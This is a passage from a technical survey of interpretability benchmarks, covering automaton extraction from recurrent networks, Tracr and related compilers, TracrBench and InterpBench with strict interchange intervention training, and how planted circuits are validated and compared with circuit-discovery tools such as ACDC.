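The network's starting point and its outputs must also match the automaton's. In such a network, small differences within a region never lead to a wrong state, so Kolen's problem does not arise. But the proof applies only to networks that perform a finite-state computation, and a researcher who has just trained a network does not know whether it performs one.

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a practical test of whether a trained network works as an automaton. They divided the activations of a network with two state units into a grid, extracted an automaton, and repeated the extraction on a finer grid. If the network works as an automaton, the extracted machine should stop growing once the grid is fine enough; otherwise it should keep growing. They trained seven networks on the Tomita languages, a standard set of seven simple languages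 that small automata can recognise. Three never became automata, even after 10,000 passes through the data, although they classified all their training strings correctly. These three had learned some other language that also fitted the examples. For one of them, the extracted machine grew from 341 states on a grid of 200 by 200 to 881 on a grid of 500 by 500, although the smallest automaton for the target language needs only three states. Another network showed no visible clusters, but its extracted machine shrank from 21 states to seven on the finer grid, which suggests that it did work as an automaton.

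Blair and Pollack describe their results as strong evidence rather than proof, because any grid is an approximation. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, later extracted faithful automata from networks trained on all seven languages, using a different method that merges the states of an automaton. Extraction can therefore succeed despite Kolen's objection, but a researcher has to check each network.

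One of Blair and Pollack's networks classified every training string correctly after 371 passes through the data, but the largest machine they extracted from it had 2,564 states. One pass later, after the weights had moved by a total distance of only 0.004, the extraction gave the correct four-state automaton. The network classified the training strings correctly both before and after this change, so only the extraction at high resolution revealed it.

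## How Tracr compiles a program into a transformer

Finite automata gave researchers a precise way to describe what a recurrent network computes. Transformers had no counterpart until *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. The paper used RASP to estimate how many layers and attention heads are enough for a task. Tracr converts RASP programs into transformer weights, a step the paper left to others.

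### The two kinds of operation in RASP

A RASP program starts from two sequences, the input tokens and their positions. For the input "hello" these are h, e, l, l, o and 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Each step of the program produces a new sequence of the same length.

Elementwise operations, which correspond roughly to MLP layers, treat each position separately. For example, tripling the position indices of "hello" gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.

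Select-aggregate operations move information between positions and correspond roughly to attention heads. The "select" part compares every pair of positions and produces a grid of ones and zeros, called a selector, with a 1 wherever the comparison holds. The "aggregate" part then goes through the grid row by row and averages the values in the columns marked 1. Suppose that each position selects itself and everything before it, and that the values to average are 10, 20 and 30:

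| Position | 10 | 20 | 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

RASP also has an operation, selector_width, that counts the 1s in each row of a selector matrix. If each letter of "hello" selects all the letters identical to it, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

The language has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also covers only tasks that a person knows how to program. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in it.

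They also trained transformers of the sizes that their programs predicted, and most reached at least 99.5 percent accuracy. When the task was to count how often each token occurs, the trained network's attention closely resembled the program's. When the task was sorting, a network with one layer fewer than the program needs did about as well, apparently by counting how often each letter of a small alphabet occurred. Training a network on a program's task therefore does not reliably plant the program in it.

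### From program to weights in six steps

The letter-counting model from the opening section comes from a program of three lines, which Lindner and colleagues call frac_prevs:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x". For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones, and the third averages the marks over the selected positions. Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps.

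1. It traces the program into a graph. The tokens and positions are the starting nodes, each operation is a further node, and arrows show which results an operation uses.
2. It infers the values that each node can take. The vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed, so the list is always finite. For inputs of up to three tokens, frac_prevs can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. For some programs the list includes values that never occur, but it never leaves out one that does.
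3. It translates each node separately into a block of network. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP block and a select-aggregate operation becomes an attention block. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so several lines of a program may end up in one block.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers. The longest path from the inputs to a node limits how late its block needs to come, and rules of thumb then combine blocks that can run side by side. The resulting order is always correct but sometimes uses more layers than necessary.
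5. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, so that writing one variable never disturbs another. The variable keeps this space in every layer, even where nothing uses it.
6. It assembles the weight matrices, merging parallel blocks into single layers.

Until the last step, Tracr represents the model in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension of the residual stream has a label. Researchers can use these labels to identify which number in the finished transformer stands for which variable.

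The programmer can store a variable as categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension that holds the number itself. An MLP block works as a lookup table for categorical variables, while for numerical ones it divides the input range into small intervals and assigns an output to each.

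### Making attention all-or-nothing

A selector contains only ones and zeros, but a real attention head produces graded weights. The head gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all tokens)

Tracr gives selected tokens a score of 1 and the others a score of 0. These scores alone would leave a lot of weight on tokens the head should ignore, so Tracr multiplies the scores by 100.

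A position in RASP may also select nothing, in which case the average defaults to 0. A real head has to attend to something, because softmax weights always add up to 1. Tracr therefore requires an extra token at the beginning of every input and gives it a score of 1/2 before the multiplication. Any selected tokens then score 100, far above the extra token's 50, and share practically all the weight equally. If no tokens are selected, the extra token's 50 is far above the others' 0, so it gets practically all the weight.

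For example, the first position of "xacx" selects only itself, so the correct output there is 1. Without the multiplication, the scores would be 1/2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the head would put a weight of 0.37 on the first "x" and 0.14 on the last, giving an output of about 0.50. Multiplying the scores by 100 brings the output to within 10⁻²¹ of 1.

The score of 1/2 does the same job as the halfway bias in KBANN, and the factor of 100 corresponds to KBANN's weights of 4. Because the factor is larger, the shortfall that builds up in KBANN's units is negligible in Tracr.

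The extra token also lets a transformer count, which is hard for an attention head because it can only average. To compute selector_width, Tracr sets the extra token's score to 1, so that the head always attends to it, and has the head read a value of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. If a position selects w tokens, the head outputs 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP layer recovers w from that fraction. The compiled sorting model uses this method to count how many numbers in the input are smaller than each one. For the input 30, 10, 20, the head produces 1/3, 1 and 1/2, and the MLP layer turns these into 2, 0 and 1, the positions the numbers should move to. Another head then moves them.

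### Running frac_prevs on "xacx"

The compiled frac_prevs model has four layers:

| Layer | Function | Result for x, a, c, x |
|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | none | no change |
| MLP 1 | computes is_x | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | computes frac_prevs | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | no change |

Two layers do nothing because Tracr builds models from pairs of layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. The program needs an MLP layer followed by an attention layer, so it uses the second half of one pair and the first half of the next.

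The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and 12 of them hold the input embeddings. These encode each token, its position, and a constant 1 that the MLP layers use to add biases. The other two dimensions hold is_x and frac_prevs.

Even a model this small can expose errors in a tool. A tool that places one of the idle layers in the circuit is unambiguously wrong. The model can also show how researchers could misread probes, which are simple classifiers they train on a network's internal activity to find where it represents a feature. The input embedding already has a dimension for the token "x", so a probe could detect that a token is an x before the first MLP layer has computed is_x. The information is present at that point, but a researcher would be mistaken to conclude that the model computes is_x there.

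### What Tracr cannot express

Tracr leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before or after each layer in ordinary transformers. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) notes that Tracr also needs biases in the MLP layers, which many recent models lack, and gives each position a fixed embedding, whereas many recent models encode position by rotating the vectors that attention compares.

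RASP programs are also limited in what they can compute, because they produce one definite value at each position. A language model instead assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its circuits often work by making some tokens slightly more or less likely. Attention in a RASP program is restricted too, since each head must divide its weight evenly among the tokens it selects.

Tracr does not support every RASP selector. The obvious way to combine conditions A and B is to add their scores, which works for "A and B" but not for "A or B". A token then scores 2 if it meets both conditions, 1 if it meets one and 0 if it meets neither. For "A and B", the extra token can have a score of 3/2, so only tokens that meet both conditions score higher. For "A or B", the head should select tokens that score 1 as well as those that score 2. But Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, so a token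 that meets both conditions outweighs a token that meets one by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, and the second token gets almost no attention. A KBANN unit does not have this problem, because its sigmoid levels off and two true alternatives activate the unit only slightly more than one does.

Lindner and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, no choice of attention weights can combine the two conditions when they concern separate variables. A programmer can instead create a combined variable with one value for every pair of values, but two variables with ten values each then need 100 dimensions. They decided against automating this, partly because it would end the one-to-one match between selectors in the program and heads in the model. They still compiled programs for every task in the RASP paper.

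Compiled models also have features that are possible but unlikely in a trained network. Most weights are exactly zero, and each variable occupies its own dimensions, so a person can often follow the computation by looking at the activations. A tool may rely on these features without anyone noticing. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream, which would spread each variable over many dimensions without changing the computation. Compression changes the model more thoroughly but may also change its mechanism.

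### The two constructions compared

KBANN and Tracr both map a symbolic structure onto the parts of a network, and several of their steps correspond closely.

| | KBANN | Tracr |
|---|---|---|
| Input | if-then rules | a RASP program |
| Translation | a rule becomes a unit and a condition becomes a heavy link | an elementwise operation becomes an MLP block and a select-aggregate operation becomes an attention block |
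| Ordering | longest path to the inputs sets a unit's level | longest path from the inputs limits a block's layer |
| Names | units keep the names of conclusions | dimensions keep the names of variables |
| Approximation to logic | weights of 4 and a sigmoid | scores multiplied by 100 and a softmax |
| Additions | light links, and optional extra inputs and units | none for learning |
| Role of the weights | starting point for training | final |

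The last two rows explain most of the practical differences. Tracr doesn't need light links because nothing in the model is supposed to change.

KBANN therefore uses training to correct wrong rules, while Tracr preserves a program's errors. A program that sorts incorrectly compiles into a transformer that sorts incorrectly in the same way, so the program still accurately describes the transformer. A test of interpretability tools needs a program that matches the network, even if that program does not solve the task.

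An untrained KBANN network that matches its rules could also be used to test interpretability tools, but Towell and Shavlik trained their networks because they wanted better classifiers.

Final weights also let researchers change the mechanism while keeping the behaviour the same. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiled two different programs for detecting an "a" followed directly by a "b". It ran both models on all 30 sequences of one to four letters made from "a" and "b", and the outputs agreed at all 98 positions. A tool that gave the same detailed account of both models would be wrong about at least one.

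### TracrBench

A useful benchmark needs many programs, but RASP is hard to write. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) therefore asked a version of GPT-4 to write RASP programs for 121 simple tasks. Only 49 of the programs were correct, so they wrote the rest by hand. The benchmark contains all 121 programs and their compiled transformers. Most of the programs use between three and ten RASP functions, but the longest uses 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million parameters.

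Thurnherr and Scheurer then set 20 programs aside as examples for the prompt and tested several models on the other 101. GPT-4 Turbo did best but wrote only 57 correct programs, even with all 20 examples and five attempts at each task. It solved 96 percent of the tasks in Python, so the main obstacle was the unfamiliar language. The RASP programs it got right were mostly short. When tasks were weighted by the number of RASP functions they need, its score fell to 0.29 out of 1.

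To count as correct, a program had to pass five checks:

- It runs without errors.
- Its outputs match those of a handwritten Python function on 1,000 inputs.
- It passes Tracr's own validator, which rejects certain programs that would not become equivalent transformers.
- It compiles into weights without errors.
- The compiled transformer gives the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs.

The last three checks are there because a program can be correct as RASP and still compile into a transformer that behaves differently. Nobody has to check whether the language model used the algorithm that the researchers had in mind. If the language model wrote an unusual algorithm, the compiled transformer uses it too, so the program is still a valid answer key.

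Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing tools but not for developing them. It is small, and its weights are much sparser and simpler than training is likely to produce.

### Compilers after Tracr

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a language and compiler that remove two of Tracr's restrictions. ALTA programs can contain loops, because the compiled transformer applies the same layer repeatedly and can stop when the computation is finished. ALTA also avoids Tracr's large lookup tables. A table of all letter combinations for checking whether a five-letter string is one of 1,000 known words needs 26⁵ entries, or almost 12 million, but ALTA can use one rule for each word. Its program for SCAN, a set of tasks that turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, has more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of variable values, but the compiled MLP layers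 need fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

Each of these rules has the form "if all of these conditions hold, change this variable", and its hidden unit works much like a KBANN "and" unit. Every condition has a weight of 1. For a rule with N conditions, the unit subtracts N − 1 from the sum and clips the result to the range 0 to 1. With four conditions, the activation is 4 − 3 = 1 if all of them hold and 0 if any of them fails. ALTA's unit outputs these values exactly, while KBANN's sigmoid would only approximate them.

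The ALTA paper mainly examines which algorithms a transformer can represent and which it can learn. One of its theorems shows that if the training examples never require some rule, or some condition in a rule, then some of the compiled weights can change without affecting any prediction on those examples. The theorem covers only the MLP weights. It assumes that training supervises the intermediate values as well as the final outputs, so even this extra supervision does not guarantee that training preserves the parts of a planted mechanism that the examples never use.

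Like Tracr, ALTA omits layer normalisation and does not support probabilistic outputs. *ALTA* mentions test cases for interpretability tools only as a possible future use. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) presents another language, PSL, which is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation given unlimited memory.

More recent projects put compiled mechanisms inside pretrained models. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) describes training a language model, layer by layer, to adopt the internal representations of a Tracr model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* describes writing exact circuits into pretrained weights without any training. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on Qwenputer, for which Divyansh Agrawal compiled a computer into a pretrained language model. Such models could be more realistic test cases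 than a Tracr model alone. But only the inserted mechanism is known, and the learned weights around it may carry out some of the same task in an unknown way.

In 2026 language models began to write network weights without a compiler. Researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could do this in a single reply, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment with the video game Breakout in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra's three networks scored 514, 550 and 307, compared with 517 in the original report. The original network resembled a compiled one in that only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero.

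A compiler follows a fixed procedure, but a language model may write weights that don't implement the design it describes. To check for this, Goworek and colleagues had two models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, independently translate one of Astra's Breakout networks back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights.

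The size of the weights also affected which boards an exact translation covered. The units that determine the move in Astra's network have weights between 200 and 1,000, so they are always fully on or off, and the Python programs matched the network even on boards that could never occur in the game. The corresponding units in a network by Opus 5.5 have weights of 3 and −3, and that network could be translated exactly into rules only for boards that can occur.

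Goworek and colleagues suggest that networks of this kind could provide more varied and realistic test cases than Tracr's. So far the method works best where a short program can solve the task. When they asked Astra for networks that recognise handwritten digits, the networks classified an average of 49.6 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 96.7 percent for a network of the same shape trained on examples.

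## Making compiled models resemble trained ones, and checking that the mechanism survives

A compiled transformer has a known mechanism, but its weights don't resemble those of ordinary trained transformers, whose mechanisms are unknown. Researchers have tried to get both a known mechanism and more natural weights by letting training alter or rebuild a planted model. Giving training more freedom makes the weights look more natural but makes it less certain that the planted mechanism is still there. KBANN had the same problem when training moved units away from the meanings their rules had given them.

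### Compressing the residual stream

Lindner and colleagues gave training very little freedom. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the residual stream for every variable, whereas trained networks seem to use superposition, which means that they store more features than they have dimensions by letting features overlap. To produce overlap in a compiled model, Lindner and colleagues placed one matrix, W, between the layers and the stream. When a layer writes its results, W squeezes them from the original D dimensions into a smaller number, d. When a layer reads from the stream, the transpose of W expands the numbers again. Every layer shares the same W, and training adjusts nothing else. It minimises the sum of two terms:

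output loss + Σᵢ (hᵢ(x) − ĥᵢ(x))²

The output loss measures how far the compressed model's answers are from the original's. In the second term, hᵢ(x) and ĥᵢ(x) are the outputs of layer i in the original and compressed models, so this term penalises any change in the intermediate results.

The letter-counting model, frac_prevs, shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without doing worse at its task, because most of its original dimensions hold information that the task doesn't need. In a version with eight dimensions, the three variables that matter (the input code for "x", is_x and frac_prevs) mostly kept their own dimensions. The codes for the letters a, b and c disappeared, and the codes for positions overlapped. The input code for "x" and is_x also shared some space, because they contain almost the same information.

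The compressed sorting model, sort_unique, still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Lindner and colleagues attribute the difference to how the compressed model stores target positions. The compiled model uses a one-hot code with a separate slot for each position, so position 2 out of 0, 1 and 2 is written as (0, 0, 1), while the compressed model seems to use a single number.

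Both codes contain the same information, which is why the model still sorts. But the compiler's label for the third slot, "1 when the target position is 2", no longer describes anything in the network. Ablation also affects the two codes differently. Averaging positions 0 and 2 gives (½, 0, ½) in the one-hot code, which never occurs in normal use, but gives 1 in the numerical code, which is an ordinary position. A correct description of the compressed model would therefore contradict the labels. A coarser label, such as "this layer computes the target position", may still be true, but cosine similarity can't show whether it is, because it compares the numbers and not their effects.

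Lindner and colleagues mention ways to give training more freedom, such as using a different matrix for each layer or changing the other weights. They expect the resulting models to be more realistic but less closely tied to the program. Gupta and colleagues object that even the compressed models are too artificial, because a component that is entirely zero in the compiled model is still entirely zero in the compressed one.

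### Training a new transformer to follow the program

For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers and used the compiled ones only as references. Weiss and colleagues had already found that a transformer can learn a program's task by another method, so training on the right answers alone would not have been enough. Gupta and colleagues therefore built on Interchange Intervention Training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researcher first decides which component of the new transformer should perform the function of each component in the reference model. Training then swaps corresponding activations in both models and penalises the new one if the outputs differ.

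Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT) adds a penalty for components that should do nothing. Let H be the compiled model, L the new transformer, b a base input, s a source input and y the correct output for b. Swap(M, V) is the output of model M on b after an interchange intervention on component V. V is a component of H, V* is its counterpart in L, and U is a component of L with no counterpart. SIIT uses three losses, summed over many pairs of inputs:

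- Interchange loss: Loss(Swap(H, V), Swap(L, V*)). A swap in a planted component must have the same effect as the matching swap in the compiled model.
- Strictness loss: Loss(y, Swap(L, U)). A swap in a component outside the circuit must leave the answer correct.
- Behaviour loss: Loss(y, L(b)). The network must give the correct answer when nobody intervenes.

"Loss" stands for cross-entropy when the output is a category and for squared error when it is a number.

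Gupta and colleagues explain the need for the strictness loss with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. Suppose the planted component A computes 3x + 2, B computes x, C computes −x, and the network adds the three results. For x = 1 the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. If A receives its activation for x = 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program's output for x = 4. The network therefore satisfies both the behaviour loss and the interchange loss. But if B receives its activation for x = 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. B and C both affect the output, but their contributions normally cancel, and IIT doesn't detect this because it never intervenes on them. The strictness loss penalises the change from 5 to 8.

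### How Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench

The collection contains 85 transformers based on Tracr programs and one based on a circuit from the research literature. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. The compiled transformers usually have one or two attention heads per layer, but the new ones have up to four so that some heads can lie outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues assigned each compiled head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer. Training a model usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor.

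The remaining model performs indirect object identification (IOI), which means completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers had worked out by hand how the language model GPT-2 does this. Gupta and colleagues planted a simplified version of GPT-2's method, which finds the name that occurs twice, passes it on, and raises the scores of all the other names.

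The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary network. For frac_prevs, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in each model with that of a normally trained transformer, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The compiled model scored 6.87, the SIIT model 0.16 and the IIT model 0.12. They also ran a circuit discovery tool at several settings, ablated the components it rejected and recorded the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, the results for SIIT models correlated at 0.80 with those for normally trained models, compared with 0.57 for compiled models and 0.86 for IIT models. IIT, the less strict method, was slightly closer to normal training on both measures, as the trade-off would suggest, but Gupta and colleagues consider its differences from SIIT too small to support a claim.

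### Whether the InterpBench circuits are true

Gupta and colleagues first tested 16 of the Tracr-based models and the IOI model. They trained the 16 until each scored 100 percent on held-out inputs by two measures. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in planted components that give the same output as in the compiled model. Strict interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in components outside the planted mechanism that leave the output unchanged. The researchers then measured how often ablating each component changes the answer. Ablating the outside components often had large effects in models trained with IIT, but almost none in the SIIT models under resample or mean ablation.

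In eight of the 16 models, however, at least one outside component changed some answers when its activation was set to zero (zero ablation). In a spam-detection model, zeroing one outside component changed 10 percent of the answers, while zeroing the planted components changed none.

The table shows the largest effect of any single outside component in seven of the models, and the accuracy that remains after mean ablation of all outside components at once.

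| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero | Accuracy, all outside ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far (frac_prevs) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Fraction of open minus closed brackets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 53% |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 95% |
| Remove consecutive duplicates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 83% |
| Keep the first copy of each token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 89% |
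| Return the input unchanged | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 63% |
| Classify tokens by emoji | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations for the zero-ablation results. The planted circuits may not be entirely accurate, or zero ablation may be an unreliable test because it can put a network into a state it never enters in normal use. Many researchers already believe the test is unreliable.

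The strictness loss makes a combination of the two plausible. It penalizes a component outside the circuit only if replacing its activation with one from another input changes the answer, so a component that adds the same amount for every input is not penalized. Replacing that component's activation with its average also changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes an amount that later layers depend on. The component carries no information about the input, yet the network needs it to get the right answer. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether a circuit should include everything the network needs or only the components that carry information about the input, so a tool that includes it is not clearly wrong.

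But constant contributions cannot explain the last column. If every outside component had a constant activation at each position in the sequence, replacing them all with their per-position averages would change nothing. The model that returns its input unchanged passes every test on single outside components almost perfectly, but it loses more than a third of its accuracy when all of them are ablated together. Some outside components must therefore vary with the input, and their combined variation must affect accuracy.

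Gupta and colleagues reply that ablating many components at once is a drastic intervention that would also disturb realistic models. They add that tasks with numerical outputs look worse because a change of 0.05 already counts as an error. But accuracy on frac_prevs is still only 29 percent with a tolerance of 0.1, and it reaches 84 percent at 0.25. These are large errors, since the correct outputs lie between 0 and 1. The evidence supports the claim that each component outside the planted circuit is nearly irrelevant on its own, but not that the circuit could do the task without all of them.

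### Closing a gap in the strictness loss

The original strictness loss swaps only one outside component at a time. In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) pointed out that this could encourage backup behaviour. If two spare heads both repeat the planted head's work and training disturbs only one of them at a time, a later layer can learn to ignore whichever head's output differs from the rest, and the spare heads keep contributing without penalty.

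To fix this, they include each outside component in the swap with probability one half, so training sometimes disturbs one of them, sometimes several and sometimes none. This mixture helps because single and joint swaps detect different faults. In the 3x + 2 network, swapping B and C together gives 5 + 4 − 4 = 5. The two changes cancel, so a test that always swapped all outside components would miss the hidden computation that a single swap reveals.

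Anders and Garriga-Alonso also combined the three losses into one. The original procedure updates the weights three times per batch, once for each loss, so each update can undo part of the previous one. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 models they added later. Many of these models score slightly below 100 percent on at least one of the two intervention measures. For example, the model that counts how often each token occurs scores 99.62 percent on the stricter measure.

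### How often planting fails

A benchmark contains only the models its makers kept, so it gives little evidence of how often the method fails. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) provide some. To get more models with known circuits, they applied the InterpBench procedure to 30 programs from TracrBench. One program did not compile within the time limit. They reloaded the transformers trained for the other 29 from saved weights and tested them on new inputs. Twenty-one failed to reproduce their program's behaviour, and the team kept the other eight.

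The failure rate of nearly three quarters may not be typical. InterpBench already includes 59 of the 121 TracrBench programs, and if the candidates came from the rest, they may have been harder to plant. Success also depends on the settings and on chance. When Gupta and colleagues varied the weight of the strictness loss and the random starting point, scores changed a lot for some tasks and hardly at all for others. But these 21 models failed the easiest check to pass, since that check looks only at outputs.

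Tan and colleagues also found problems in InterpBench itself. Of the 84 models they considered, they excluded one because the released version was defective and 48 because their circuits duplicated those of eight other models. Many InterpBench tasks apply a single function to each number, such as doubling, squaring or taking the cosine, and programs of this kind can easily have identical circuits. The collection therefore contains far fewer distinct circuits than models.

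Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the early models and report that some do not work as intended and others memorise their answers. They consider the first five in the table above the most robust. In all five, zero ablation shows some dependence on components outside the circuit, so the models that best represent a real algorithm do not have the cleanest circuits.

### Several circuits in one model

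Each InterpBench model performs one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to reproduce this sharing. They designed circuits by hand for four tasks, including checking whether brackets balance and removing repeated letters, and first confirmed that SIIT could train each circuit into its own transformer. They then trained several circuits into one transformer, sharing the MLPs but giving each circuit separate attention heads. An extra token at the start of each input identifies the task, and one otherwise unused head reads it.

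Sharing makes interchange interventions harder to define. If the base input consists of letters and the source input consists of brackets, swapping the task token means the network must check whether a string of letters is balanced, and the program defines no output for that. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced the tokens from the wrong vocabulary with random ones from the right vocabulary, which lets training continue but makes part of the reference behaviour arbitrary.

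They hoped that the shared MLPs would contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and are common in language models, but did not have time to check. They also point out a problem with using such models to test sparse autoencoders. If an autoencoder does not find the expected features, either the autoencoder is poor or SIIT failed to plant them, and you can't tell which from the test unless someone has verified by other means that the features are there.

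Other researchers have worked out by hand how many circuits could share one network. *Circuits in Superposition* describes a way to compress many small networks into a larger one that performs all their tasks. It miscalculated how errors accumulate over several layers, and in its design they would have grown too large. *Circuits in Superposition 2* presents a corrected version. A model designed to contain a mechanism may also not contain it. Braun and colleagues proposed a small trained model as an example of computation in superposition, but *Compressed computation under L loss is likely computation in superposition* reports that Bhagat and colleagues later showed the model does not compute that way.

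A pretrained language model already performs many other tasks, so a circuit planted in it has realistic surroundings. *Tracr-Injection* tests this approach by planting three algorithms in GPT-2-large, which check brackets, count the letter "x" and add two numbers. It trains the model to answer correctly, to produce activations that a linear map can turn into the compiled model's residual stream, and to stay close to its original behaviour on ordinary text. On inputs like those in training, accuracy was 99.9 percent for brackets, 99.2 percent for counting and 95.0 percent for addition.

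The results on other inputs were mixed. On bracket strings three times as long, the model scored 98.5 percent, ten points more than a model with ordinary fine-tuning. On counting strings three times as long, it scored 2.8 percent. When the researchers replaced every "y" with a "z", which should not affect the number of "x"s, it scored 4.6 percent. Adding noise to the planted variables harmed the model more than adding noise elsewhere, so it used them. But at least for counting, it had not learned the general algorithm, and the answer key holds only for inputs close to the training data.

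### Checks before calling a circuit known

These results suggest six checks that a builder should make before using a planted model to judge a tool.

1. Reload the saved weights and compare the outputs with the program's on new inputs, including inputs that a lazy solution would get wrong. Almost all random bracket strings are unbalanced, so a network that always answers "unbalanced" is about 99 percent accurate. Anders and Garriga-Alonso had to construct their data so that different kinds of failure were common.

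2. Swap activations in every planted component, especially those in the middle of the circuit. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes further training that concentrates GPT-2's own IOI circuit in fewer components. Swaps in the heads that produce the final name gave the predicted answer 99.5 percent of the time both with and without this training, so they revealed nothing about its effect. Swaps one step earlier gave the predicted answer 93.0 percent of the time with the training and 64.5 percent without it.

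3. Swap outside components one at a time, in random groups and all together. Single swaps can miss backup behaviour, and swapping everything at once can miss effects that cancel out.

4. Repeat the test with mean and zero ablation, and decide in advance whether a component with a constant contribution counts as part of the circuit.

5. State how detailed the answer key is. SIIT ties whole attention heads and MLPs to the program, but does not determine how they encode their results. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) goes further than listing components and labels 163 of them in 84 InterpBench circuits with the program variable that each should compute. Such a label needs an interchange test of that particular component, because a high average can hide one that has changed its role.

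6. Test every possible input if the model is small enough. InterpBench relies on random samples, which can miss rare failures. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead translates small circuits into logical formulas, so that an automatic solver can check whether a circuit makes the same decision as its program on every input in a stated range. The same approach can check whether each connection in the circuit is necessary under a given kind of ablation.

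## Setting up the test: graph, interventions and score

Once a planted circuit has passed its checks, researchers can use it as an answer key. A tool's score still depends on how they set up the test: which parts of the network they count as components, what replaces a component when the tool removes it, and how they compare the tool's circuit with the key. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made the same choices. Towell and Shavlik had less to decide, because a KBANN network is already a graph of named units joined by links.

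### Components and connections

Circuit discovery treats a transformer as a graph. Its nodes are components such as attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge means that one component reads another's output. Edges far outnumber nodes because all components share the residual stream, so each can read from every earlier one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a graph of GPT-2 Small with about 32,900 edges.

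An attention head can be one node in the graph or several. It computes attention scores by comparing "queries" with "keys", and then averages "values" using those scores. Conmy and colleagues give every head a separate input for each of the three. In the letter-counting model, frac_prevs, the program selects positions in one line and averages the marks in the next, but Tracr combines both lines in a single head. If that head is one node, the correct graph has an edge to it from the input embedding and another from the MLP layer that makes the marks. With separate inputs, the embedding must connect to the queries and keys, and the MLP layer to the values. A tool that connects the MLP layer to the queries is then wrong, though its answer would be scored as correct if the head were one node.

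A graph can also have separate nodes for each position in the sequence. In a small model that completes Python documentation, one head does two different jobs at different positions. Conmy and colleagues' discovery algorithm, ACDC, could not separate these jobs because their graph did not distinguish positions.

The graph can be no finer than the answer key. SIIT ties whole heads and MLPs to a program, so InterpBench has no correct answer for single neurons. Tracr allows a finer test because it labels every dimension of the residual stream. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on frac_prevs at the level of single dimensions, the circuit it found included no unused parts.

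Software packages may count edges differently even for the same graph. Miller and colleagues' library, AutoCircuit, leaves out two kinds of connection that Conmy and colleagues' code includes. Edge counts and error rates can be compared only between tests that use the same graph and count edges the same way.

### ACDC step by step

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) tries removing edges one at a time and keeps those that matter. It needs a set of inputs, a corrupted partner for each input, and a threshold τ. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the network must complete a sentence with whichever of two names has occurred only once. The corrupted partner has three different names, so it has no correct completion.

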